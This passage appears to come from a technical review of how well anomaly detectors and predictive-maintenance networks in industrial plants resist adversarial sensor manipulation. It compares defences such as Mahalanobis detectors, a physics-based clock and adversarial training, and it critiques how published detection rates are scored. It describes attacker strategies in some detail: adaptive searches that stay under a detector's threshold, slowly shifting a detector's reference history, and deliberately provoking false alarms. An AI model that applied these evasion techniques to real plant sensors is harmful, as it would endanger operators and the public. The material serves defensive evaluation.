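The fixed attack adds the same small changes to every window, computed in advance to maximise the network's error. It lowered the prediction by 65.3 cycles on average. The adaptive attacker runs a new search for changes that stay under each defence's threshold.

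The researchers tested four defences. A Mahalanobis detector checks the sensor window. Adversarial training retrains the network on altered readings and raises no alarms. A width rule flags a window when the predictions of several networks spread too far apart. The physics clock flags a prediction if remaining life has risen or fallen faster than the engine could have used it up. The last two columns give the share of healthy windows on which the attack caused a false order.

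| Defence | Clean windows flagged | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | not tested |
| Mahalanobis detector | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial training | not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Width rule | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Physics clock | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The adaptive attacker got past the Mahalanobis detector on every window tried. It shifted the prediction by a median of 54.1 cycles, and on half of the windows the shift was enough to cause a false order. The detector had blocked the fixed attack completely and flagged fewer clean windows than the clock, so a designer who tested only against the fixed attack would choose it.

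The old changes barely affected the retrained network, but new ones designed for it worked about half the time. The width rule did worst, probably because an attacker can shift all the networks' outputs in the same direction, as a false inlet speed did with most of the heat-exchanger networks.

For the adaptive column, the researchers calculated the clock's worst case exactly on every healthy window. For the other defences, they ran a search on 1,000 healthy windows, which may have missed better attacks. The clock's lead against an attacker who gets a single window is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

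Another C-MAPSS subset, with six operating conditions, shows why the fixed attack should also be tested without a defence. Undefended, the system gave false orders on only 4.9% of healthy windows under this attack, so almost any defence would have seemed effective against it.

### Why the clock allows a bound

An engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The clock takes the last 30 predictions that it accepted, subtracts from each the number of cycles that have passed since, and uses the median as a reference. It flags a new prediction that lies too far below the reference. It also flags one too far above, using a version of the reference that lets an engine near the cap stay there. (A third test flags predictions whose margin of error reaches too far below zero.)

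Suppose the reference is 100 cycles, the threshold is 20, and the network would predict 97 from genuine readings. The clock accepts any prediction down to 80, so an attacker can lower the prediction by at most 17 cycles without raising a flag. This limit holds whatever the attacker does to the sensors and however fragile the network is, because the check applies directly to the prediction on which the maintenance decision depends.

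The Mahalanobis detector limits how unusual the readings can be, but it does not limit the prediction error, because a fragile network can make a large error on readings that are only slightly unusual. The detector's designer can only search for the worst-case error, and a better search may find a larger one.

It therefore makes sense to put at least one limit on the quantity whose error does the harm. The more predictable that quantity is, the tighter the limit can be. In *ConfGuard*'s simulated fleets, the single-window attacker caused false orders on 5.5% of healthy windows when the network's errors varied smoothly from cycle to cycle, 28.5% when they were noisier, and 65.9% when the network noticed wear only late in an engine's life. A clock would not help predict something like the heat exchanger's inlet speed, which an operator may change at any moment.

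On real data from an air compressor on the Porto metro, the clock let the attacker cause false maintenance orders on 10.4% of healthy windows and hide an approaching failure on 18.3% of critical ones. The check's threshold was 2.5 days of remaining life, but the system orders urgent maintenance when 2 days remain, so the check tolerated a larger error than the one it needed to catch.

One false alarm from the clock can start a run of them, because successive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles and the clock leaves rejected predictions out of its history. When the researchers set the threshold as if windows were independent, a clock with a history of five predictions flagged 14.0% of clean windows instead of the intended 5%. They then set the threshold using whole engine records, which keeps the expected share at or below 5% as long as new engines resemble the old ones. This requires at least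 19 engine records for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate.

### An attacker who moves in small steps

The clock's 4.6% is based on the assumption that the history is genuine, but a patient attacker can change that history. A simulated attacker started when the engine began to wear and lowered every prediction as far as the clock would accept. False orders reached 63.8% of healthy windows, and the clock raised no alarm on any engine before the first harmful order.

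Each accepted prediction enters the history and lowers the reference, much as a rolling baseline follows slow drift. The bound limits each step, so the attacker needs several windows, but *ConfGuard* estimates that about four could be enough. With a history of five predictions, which is easier to shift than a longer one, the attacker succeeded on 86.8% of healthy windows.

The clock's 63.8% and the Mahalanobis detector's 50.4% are not comparable, so the higher figure does not mean the clock is worse. The patient attacker used against the clock is idealised and can choose any prediction within the attack's reach without finding the readings that produce it, whereas the search against the Mahalanobis detector had to find actual readings. The researchers did not test the two checks together, which would force an attacker to satisfy both.

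Tightening the threshold helps only a little. For the clock with a history of five, raising the false alarm rate on clean windows from 3.0% to 16.5% cut the patient attacker's success rate from 86.8% to 77.5%. If each alarm takes half an hour of a planner's time, costing $45, false alarms cost $7.44 per decision instead of $1.33.

A better remedy is to use a reference that the attacker cannot rewrite. Updating the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles cut false orders from 63.8% to 48.0% without increasing false alarms. With inspections every 50 cycles, false orders rose to 65.5% because the reference became too old to track the engine. The researchers also suggest treating a long run of falling predictions as a warning sign, but give no results for this. A running sum of the gaps between prediction and reference, like the CUSUM on residuals, would be one way to detect this.

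*ConfGuard* prices a missed failure at $50,000 and unnecessary maintenance at $200, so hiding a real failure would cost far more than triggering a false order. The patient attacker hid failures at a rate of 22.1%, with or without the clock. The network limited this attack, because small changes to the readings could typically raise its prediction by only 8.8 cycles, but could lower it by 67.0. Another network's prediction might be easier to raise, so a designer should measure how far small changes can move it in each direction.

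### Small changes to learned detectors

If the detector is itself a neural network, small changes to the readings can mislead it too. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) computed changes to make the detector's error as large as possible, altering each reading by at most 0.1 standard deviations. Changes this small would almost never trigger a z-score limit.

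One of Tariq and colleagues' three targets was a detector that the Korea Aerospace Research Institute used to monitor its KOMPSAT-5 satellite. The detector predicts the satellite's next readings and flags large prediction errors. The attack multiplied those errors by 5 to 42 across the satellite's ten subsystems. An attacker who had only a simpler substitute network could multiply them by 2 to 26. The errors rose above the threshold everywhere, so the detector flagged normal and abnormal data alike. After the team reported the problem, the detector's developers confirmed it on the deployed system, which was offline when the paper appeared.

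The reported damage is a fall in F1, a score that combines precision with the detection rate, to 0.50 on every subsystem. That score does not fit a detector that flags everything, which would have an F1 of about 0.02 on the satellite data because only 1% of it is abnormal. The prediction errors are better evidence of the damage.

The attacks mostly raised anomaly scores, so these results are better evidence of how an attacker can cause false alarms than of how one can hide an attack. The concealment experiments by Zizzo and colleagues and by Erba and colleagues are more informative about hiding.

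### Whether training helps

*ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) trains an autoencoder as a detector against a second network, the generator. The generator replaces short stretches of a window with each sensor's average, choosing the stretches that raise the anomaly score most. The detector then learns to keep its score low on both the original and the altered window. The two networks take turns, and a penalty stops the generator from altering too much.

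Training with the generator made the detector better at finding ordinary anomalies. Its average score over ten datasets was 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.23 for the same detector trained without the generator. It also lost accuracy more slowly than three other detectors when Hojjati and Armanfard added random noise, including sudden spikes and noise that drifts over time.

That is good evidence about faulty sensors, but random noise is not designed to exploit a detector's weak points. Nobody in the experiment attacked the finished detector with knowledge of how it works. In the engine test, adversarial training of the prediction network looked excellent until the attacker adapted to it, and the same could happen here.

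The generator also produces only inputs meant to raise the score, so the detector is not trained against an attacker who wants to lower it. The training might even help such an attacker, because the detector learns to treat a stretch of readings replaced by their average as normal. Such a stretch looks a bit like a frozen sensor, and freezing a sensor is a simple way to hide a change in the plant.

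Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, offer a guarantee instead of training. Their method makes 1,000 copies of a window, adds random noise to each, scores them and uses the median score. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that the result cannot switch between normal and abnormal unless the attacker changes the window by more than a calculated distance. They measure this distance with dynamic time warping, which aligns two series in time before comparing them, so a short delay counts as a small change. The guarantee covers both attacks that hide anomalies and attacks that trigger false alarms.

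The guaranteed distances are small, averaging between 0.06 and 0.18 on the four datasets that Liu and colleagues used for their attack test, where the attacker had a budget of 1.0. The defence still helped, for example raising F1 under attack from 0.25 to 0.46 on data from computer servers, but the guarantee doesn't apply beyond the guaranteed distance, so the gain there depends on the particular attack. The guarantee is also defined by how far the readings move, not by how much harm they do, and an attacker who can report any value from a sensor can exceed the guaranteed distance.

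### Alarms that an attacker provokes on purpose

An attacker may want to set off the alarm. *ConfGuard* tested sensor changes designed to trigger the clock, which then sent 96.1% of maintenance decisions to a human planner. At $45 per referral, this averages about $43 per decision, compared with $3.60 in normal operation on the same kind of engine data, and the planners gain nothing from the work.

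No threshold prevents this, because anyone who controls a sensor can set off any detector by sending an impossible value. Small changes like those in the satellite test are worse in one respect, because the readings look ordinary and operators cannot tell from them why the alarms are sounding.

How much an attacker gains by provoking an alarm depends on the response. If every flag stops the plant, altering one reading is enough to shut it down. If the operators tire of the alarms and raise the threshold, a later attack can alter readings more without being flagged. If the system switches to a protected instrument that is good enough to run on, the attacker gains very little.

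*ConfGuard* suggests watching the alarm rate across the whole fleet. Clean engines should trigger alarms on no more than 5% of windows on average, so a much higher rate is evidence of an attack. The paper also suggests limiting the number of alarms per engine, but tests neither idea. An attacker could exploit such a limit by deliberately triggering alarms until the engine reaches it, then starting the real attack.

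A tester can measure this exposure by reversing the adaptive search, so that it looks for the smallest change to clean readings that raises an alarm rather than the most harmful readings that raise none. The tester then estimates how much harm the response to that alarm would cause.

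## Reading published detection rates

Few studies run an adaptive test, so a reader usually has to judge a detector by its rate on recorded or simulated attacks. Rates from different papers seldom measure the same thing and cannot be ranked against each other. Four questions bring out most of the differences:

- What counts as detected: a reading, a window or a whole attack?
- How often does the detector flag clean data at the same threshold?
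- Do the data come from a working plant, a testbed or a simulator?
- Who made the attacks, and did they know about the detector?

### One recording, several detection rates

Changing only the unit of a detection rate can reverse a comparison between detectors. Wolsing and colleagues ran several detectors on the SWaT recording and scored each in several ways. PASAD, the most elaborate of the three below, flags departures from repeating patterns in each sensor's readings.

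| Detector | Attacks detected | Attacked seconds flagged | Separate false alarms | Alarm time outside attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-of-change limit | 69% | under 1% | 64 | 6 minutes |
| Range limit | 64% | 81% | 9 | 4 hours |
| PASAD | 44% | 72% | 14 | 23 hours |

The rate-of-change limit fires when a reading jumps, usually at the start or end of an attack, so it detects the most attacks but flags almost none of the time under attack. PASAD raises few alarms, but they last for hours. Ten of them covered 16 attacks, so some attacks counted as detected even though they began while an alarm was already sounding.

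SWaT's ten-hour attack distorts row-based rates further, because a detector that caught only that attack would flag about 66% of attacked rows. In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) retested published neural networks on SWaT. Three of them (DAGMM, OmniAnomaly and USAD) flagged 63% of attacked rows, and about 99% of their flags were correct. On a score that gives short and long attacks equal weight, with a threshold chosen to suit that score, the same three networks covered only 29% to 34% of an average attack.

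### Point adjustment

Many papers apply point adjustment before they calculate a score. If the detector flags any time step of an attack, the scorer marks every time step of that attack as detected. This makes some sense, because an operator needs only one alarm to start looking. But the scorer still counts false alarms one time step at a time, so one lucky detection in an attack lasting 1,000 time steps can add 1,000 true positives, while a false alarm at one time step adds only one false positive.

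A detector that ignores the sensors and flags 1% of seconds at random has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of missing every second of a 1,000-second attack. If it flags at least one, point adjustment counts all 1,000 as detected, although the detector flags only about ten on average. If every attack is that long and attacks take up 12.2% of all seconds, as they do in SWaT, point adjustment raises the detector's per-second detection rate from 1% to nearly 100% and its F1 from 0.02 to 0.97. On a day without attacks, the same detector would flag about 864 seconds.

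Sarfraz and colleagues ran this comparison on SWaT.

| Detector | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| MERLIN | 0.934 | 0.217 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 |
| Graph Deviation Network | 0.866 | 0.810 |
| Range limit | 0.234 | 0.231 |

With point adjustment, random flags beat every real detector. Without it, random flags and MERLIN, a method that searches for unusual stretches of data, score about 0.22, which is what a detector earns by flagging everything. (Sarfraz and colleagues describe their random detector as flagging half of all time steps, which would score only about 0.36 with point adjustment. They probably gave each step a random score and then picked the best threshold, as they did for the other detectors.)

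One remedy, proposed in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), is to subtract the score a random detector would get, then rescale so that a perfect detector still scores 1. Using the figures above, PCA's corrected score is 0.79 without point adjustment and −1.8 with it. Readers can do the same calculation for any paper that includes a random baseline.

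Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested several proposed replacements for point adjustment on six benchmarks. In a single run, a random detector rarely came close to the best real one under any of these measures. Lyu then ran the random detector several times and kept its best result. Under affiliation-F1, it needed only three tries to reach 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the data series. It needed 9 to 11 tries under measures based on the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. Its scores on measures based on precision and recall barely improved. A paper's results therefore depend on whether it reports an average over runs or the best of them.

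### Rates without a false-alarm rate

Some papers give no detection rate at a usable threshold. In their 2025 study of a sodium loop, Blakely and colleagues reported only the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which averaged between 0.580 and 0.785 for their four detectors. AUC is the probability that an attacked reading gets a higher score than a clean one. It covers every threshold, including those that would set off too many alarms for a control room to handle.

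Detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacked readings at a low false-alarm rate. If the scores for clean and attacked readings are both Gaussian with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.785 catches about 2% of attacked readings at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Another detector could reach the same AUC by separating 57% of attacked readings perfectly from clean ones and scoring the rest at random, and it would catch about 57% at that false-alarm rate.

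A paper that states its threshold may still have chosen it using the test labels, whereas an operator has no labelled attacks to tune on. Sarfraz and colleagues, for example, picked the threshold that gave each detector its best F1 on the test data. They did this to match the papers they were checking, and said they were not happy with the practice.

The choice of measure can also determine which method ranks best. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes how a team in Aachen compared methods for turning readings into discrete labels, a step some detectors need. One method had the highest accuracy, another the highest recall, and a third did best on measures that combine detection with timing.

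### Why simple tests look strong on public datasets

Wolsing and colleagues found 63 papers that tested anomaly detectors on SWaT. Attack-by-attack results were available for twelve of the detectors, which caught between 13 and 32 of the 36 attacks, with an average of 25.0. The range limit alone caught 23 and the rate-of-change limit alone caught 25. Combined with two tests of how long and how often sensors, pumps and valves stay in each state, the two limits caught 27, with 23 false alarms over the whole attack recording.

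The range limit was also very loose. Wolsing and colleagues took each channel's lowest and highest clean values and extended that range by half its width on each side, so a reading on a channel that varies has to leave the normal range by half its width to trigger an alarm. (A channel that never changed in the clean data has no margin, so any change triggers one.) If a sensor's clean readings are evenly spread, the extended limits lie √12, or about 3.5, standard deviations from the mean. That is looser than a z-score limit of 3, which can never fire on an in-range value from such a sensor. Many recorded SWaT attacks push readings past the extended limits, either directly or through their effects.

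This explains how simple limits can catch most SWaT attacks and none of the heat-exchanger attacks, which stayed within one standard deviation of the mean. SWaT's attackers had no detector to avoid, and some real attackers are no more careful. Wolsing and colleagues cite the intruder at a Florida water plant in 2021 who raised the sodium hydroxide setting about a hundredfold. A range limit is worth installing for such cases, but its detection rate on SWaT does not predict how well it would detect an attacker who keeps the readings in range.

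The same range limit caught 86% of attacks in the HAI dataset, 50% in WADI and 8% in WDT, which comes from a water-distribution testbed. Some of the WDT attacks, such as network scans, do not target the physical process, and the complex detectors also did badly on WDT.

Preprocessing matters as much as the choice of test. On SWaT, Wolsing and colleagues' range limit had an F1 of 0.78, while the one in Sarfraz and colleagues' table has 0.231. Wolsing and colleagues dropped seven channels whose behaviour had changed since the clean recording, whereas the range limit in the table kept all 51 and used the exact clean range with no margin. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 90% of clean rows, probably because a few channels had drifted.

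Sarfraz and colleagues show the same effect on WADI. Their range limit scored 0.101 with all 127 channels and 0.465 with a subset of 112 that some earlier papers used. They found that researchers often choose a subset without naming the channels or giving a reason, and sometimes score competing methods on different subsets.

They also found that PCA beat all seven published detectors they retested on SWaT. A simple linear model they trained to imitate the Graph Deviation Network had an F1 of 0.808, against 0.810 for the original. They concluded that the added complexity brings very little benefit on these datasets, and that SWaT is too flawed to remain a benchmark.

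Those comparisons date from 2022 and 2024. In February 2026, Zhevnenko and colleagues tested 14 models on seven datasets, with thresholds fixed on validation data, and found that none was best overall. On clean SWaT data, a graph autoencoder had an F1 of 0.804, against 0.762 and 0.759 for two related models. With noise added to the readings, its F1 fell to 0.677, the lowest of the three, against 0.756 and 0.680.

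### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a real plant

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) is the most useful recent test for someone choosing a detector. Blakely ran eleven detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 53 channels, and on recordings from a real sodium test loop with 143 channels. He fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.1% before seeing any results. For a detector that decides every 30 seconds, this allows about three false alarms a day.

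The detectors fall into four families. The classical detectors are PCA, an isolation forest, change-point detection (which measures how fast readings change) and Hotelling's T² (which is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance). The neural detectors are an autoencoder and a recurrent network that forecasts readings. Two dependency detectors check whether channels still relate to one another as they did in the clean data, and three causal detectors learn which channels drive which others.

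Blakely created nine disturbances and applied them to copies of clean recordings. The simulator lacks the equipment for two of them. Each disturbance comes in four severities. The main results use the second, which often moves values far from normal operation but always keeps them within a permitted range for each channel. The table gives the share of attacked time steps that the best detector in each family flagged, first on the simulator and then on the plant. It omits one disturbance, a replay of earlier readings, which no family caught on either system.

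| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False oscillation in the flow | 1.00 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 |
| Small setpoint changes like an operator's | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.65 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Related channels moved together | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.09 |
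| Lower precision and added noise | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.17 |
| Several thermocouples moved together | – / 1.00 | – / 0.12 | – / 0.02 | – / 1.00 |
| Readings pinned at abnormal values | – / 1.00 | – / 0.10 | – / 0.02 | – / 0.00 |

On the simulator, the classical family had a detection rate of 1.00 for six of the seven disturbances. On the plant, it kept that rate for five of the six, but its rate for the flow oscillation fell to 0.06. The neural family lost far more. Its rate for slow drift, for example, fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Blakely does not know why detection was worse on the plant. The two processes differ in many ways, so the experiment can't show that simulation itself was the reason.

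A limit alarm, which checks readings against the permitted range, raised no false alarms on the plant, but its median detection rate over eight disturbances was zero at the three lower severities and 11% at the highest. These attacks would get past the range limit that performed so well on SWaT.

Classical detectors could still catch attacks that stay within a sensor's permitted range because a steady plant uses little of that range. In one simulator channel that Blakely describes, normal readings have a standard deviation of about 5% of the range, while the second severity level draws values with a standard deviation of about 17%. If an attack set the channel to such a value, even a z-score limit of 3 would flag it more than a third of the time. Attacks on the heat exchanger's inlet temperature would be harder to catch this way because its normal readings fill their range.

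The table overstates how well the detectors would perform in use because it reports the best member of each family for each disturbance, and a designer could not know in advance which that would be. A designer would need more than one detector, because change-point detection did no better than chance on the plant when related channels moved by a constant amount, and PCA almost perfectly separated the pinned readings that change-point detection missed. Running all four classical detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each could produce up to about 12 false alarms a day.

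The detectors had also trained on the clean version of the same period that the test altered, so the test did not cover drift after training, such as that of SWaT's analysers. The plant was almost always in steady operation, with no start-ups or shutdowns in the record. Blakely expects learned models to do better on a plant that changes state often. None of the disturbances was designed to evade a detector.

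Blakely also checked whether detectors rank in the same order on the simulator as on the plant, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate, the coefficient was 0.54, and about 22% of detector pairs were in the opposite order. With so few detectors, some of this agreement could be due to chance. The order changed more between two disturbances on the same system, with a median coefficient of 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator, than between the two systems under the same disturbance, with a median of 0.60. A ranking therefore depends at least as much on the attacks as on the plant.

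### What an 83.3% detection rate rests on

Headline rates can be much higher than these. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, 2025) models which sensors and actuators drive which others, and scores each reading by its distance from the value predicted from its causes. It reports an F1 of 0.944 on SWaT and a detection rate of 83.3% on "stealthy" attacks, meaning slow changes to sensor readings.

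The stealthy category contains six attacks, so 83.3% is five out of six. If the six were a random sample of such attacks, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 36% to almost 100%. The paper's margin of 6.8 points probably describes variation between repeated runs on the same six attacks. Homaei and colleagues call the result clearly better than the baselines but give no baseline rates for this category. They also don't define when an attack counts as detected.

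The paper also omits the false-alarm rate. Its breakdown by attack type lists 20 false positives in total, with no unit. If the paper calculated precision and recall per second, they imply the detector flagged about 0.7% of clean seconds, or roughly 630 seconds a day. Homaei and colleagues also claim 74% fewer false positives than correlation-based methods, but their SWaT precision and recall imply reductions of 22% to 72%, depending on the baseline.

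The six attacks come from the 2015 recording, so the 83.3% is evidence only about attackers who were not trying to avoid this detector. It can't be compared with Blakely's 0.06 or with the 75% that Wolsing and colleagues' simple tests reached on all 36 attacks.

### The main rates side by side

An "implied" false-alarm rate below is a calculation from published precision and recall.

| Check | Attack | Unit | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
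|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score limit of 3 on one Gaussian sensor, calculated | Constant shift of one standard deviation | Reading | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| Roy and colleagues: limit of 3 on network predictions | One input altered, within one standard deviation of the mean | Successful attack | Not reported | 0% |
| Imgrund and colleagues: variance test on GenCast inputs, calculated | Least noise that produces an extreme forecast | Altered input | Not reported | 0.2% to 3.1% |
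| Deng and colleagues: PCA on weather inputs | FABLE | Altered input | About 4%, implied | 7% |
| Deng and colleagues: isolation forest on weather inputs | FABLE | Altered input | About 50%, implied | 95% |
| Chebolu and colleagues: residual test on a hydraulic rig | Random error in one channel | Machine cycle | 3.2% | 82.8% |
| Nijsse and colleagues: nine invariants on SWaT | Recorded attacks | Attack with over 1% of its rows flagged | 0.36% of rows | 57% (20 of 35) |
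| Wolsing and colleagues: range limit on SWaT | Recorded attacks | Whole attack | 9 false alarms in the recording | 64% (23 of 36) |
| Sarfraz and colleagues: PCA on SWaT | Recorded attacks | Row | About 0.4%, implied | 73% |
| Homaei and colleagues: causal digital twin on SWaT | Six slow recorded attacks | Attack, not defined | Not reported | 83.3% |
| Blakely: best classical detector | False flow oscillation | 30-second time step | 0.1% | 100% on the simulator, 6% on the plant |
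| Blakely: best neural detector | Slow drift with dropouts | 30-second time step | 0.1% | 100% on the simulator, 10% on the plant |
| Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues: several detectors in Melbourne | Thirty-day ramp on five counters | Attack with any alarm in the first week | About 1.1% of hours | 47% to 74%, against 84% expected by chance |
| Erba and colleagues: autoencoder on WADI | Recorded attacks, no concealment | Time step | 1% | 68% |
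| Erba and colleagues: the same autoencoder | Adaptive, with four sensors altered | Time step | 1% | 12% |
| *ConfGuard*: Mahalanobis detector on engine data | Adaptive | Window | 1.9% | 0% |
| *ConfGuard*: physics clock on engine data | Adaptive, one window at a time | Window | 2.7% | Not measured; false orders on 4.6% of healthy windows |
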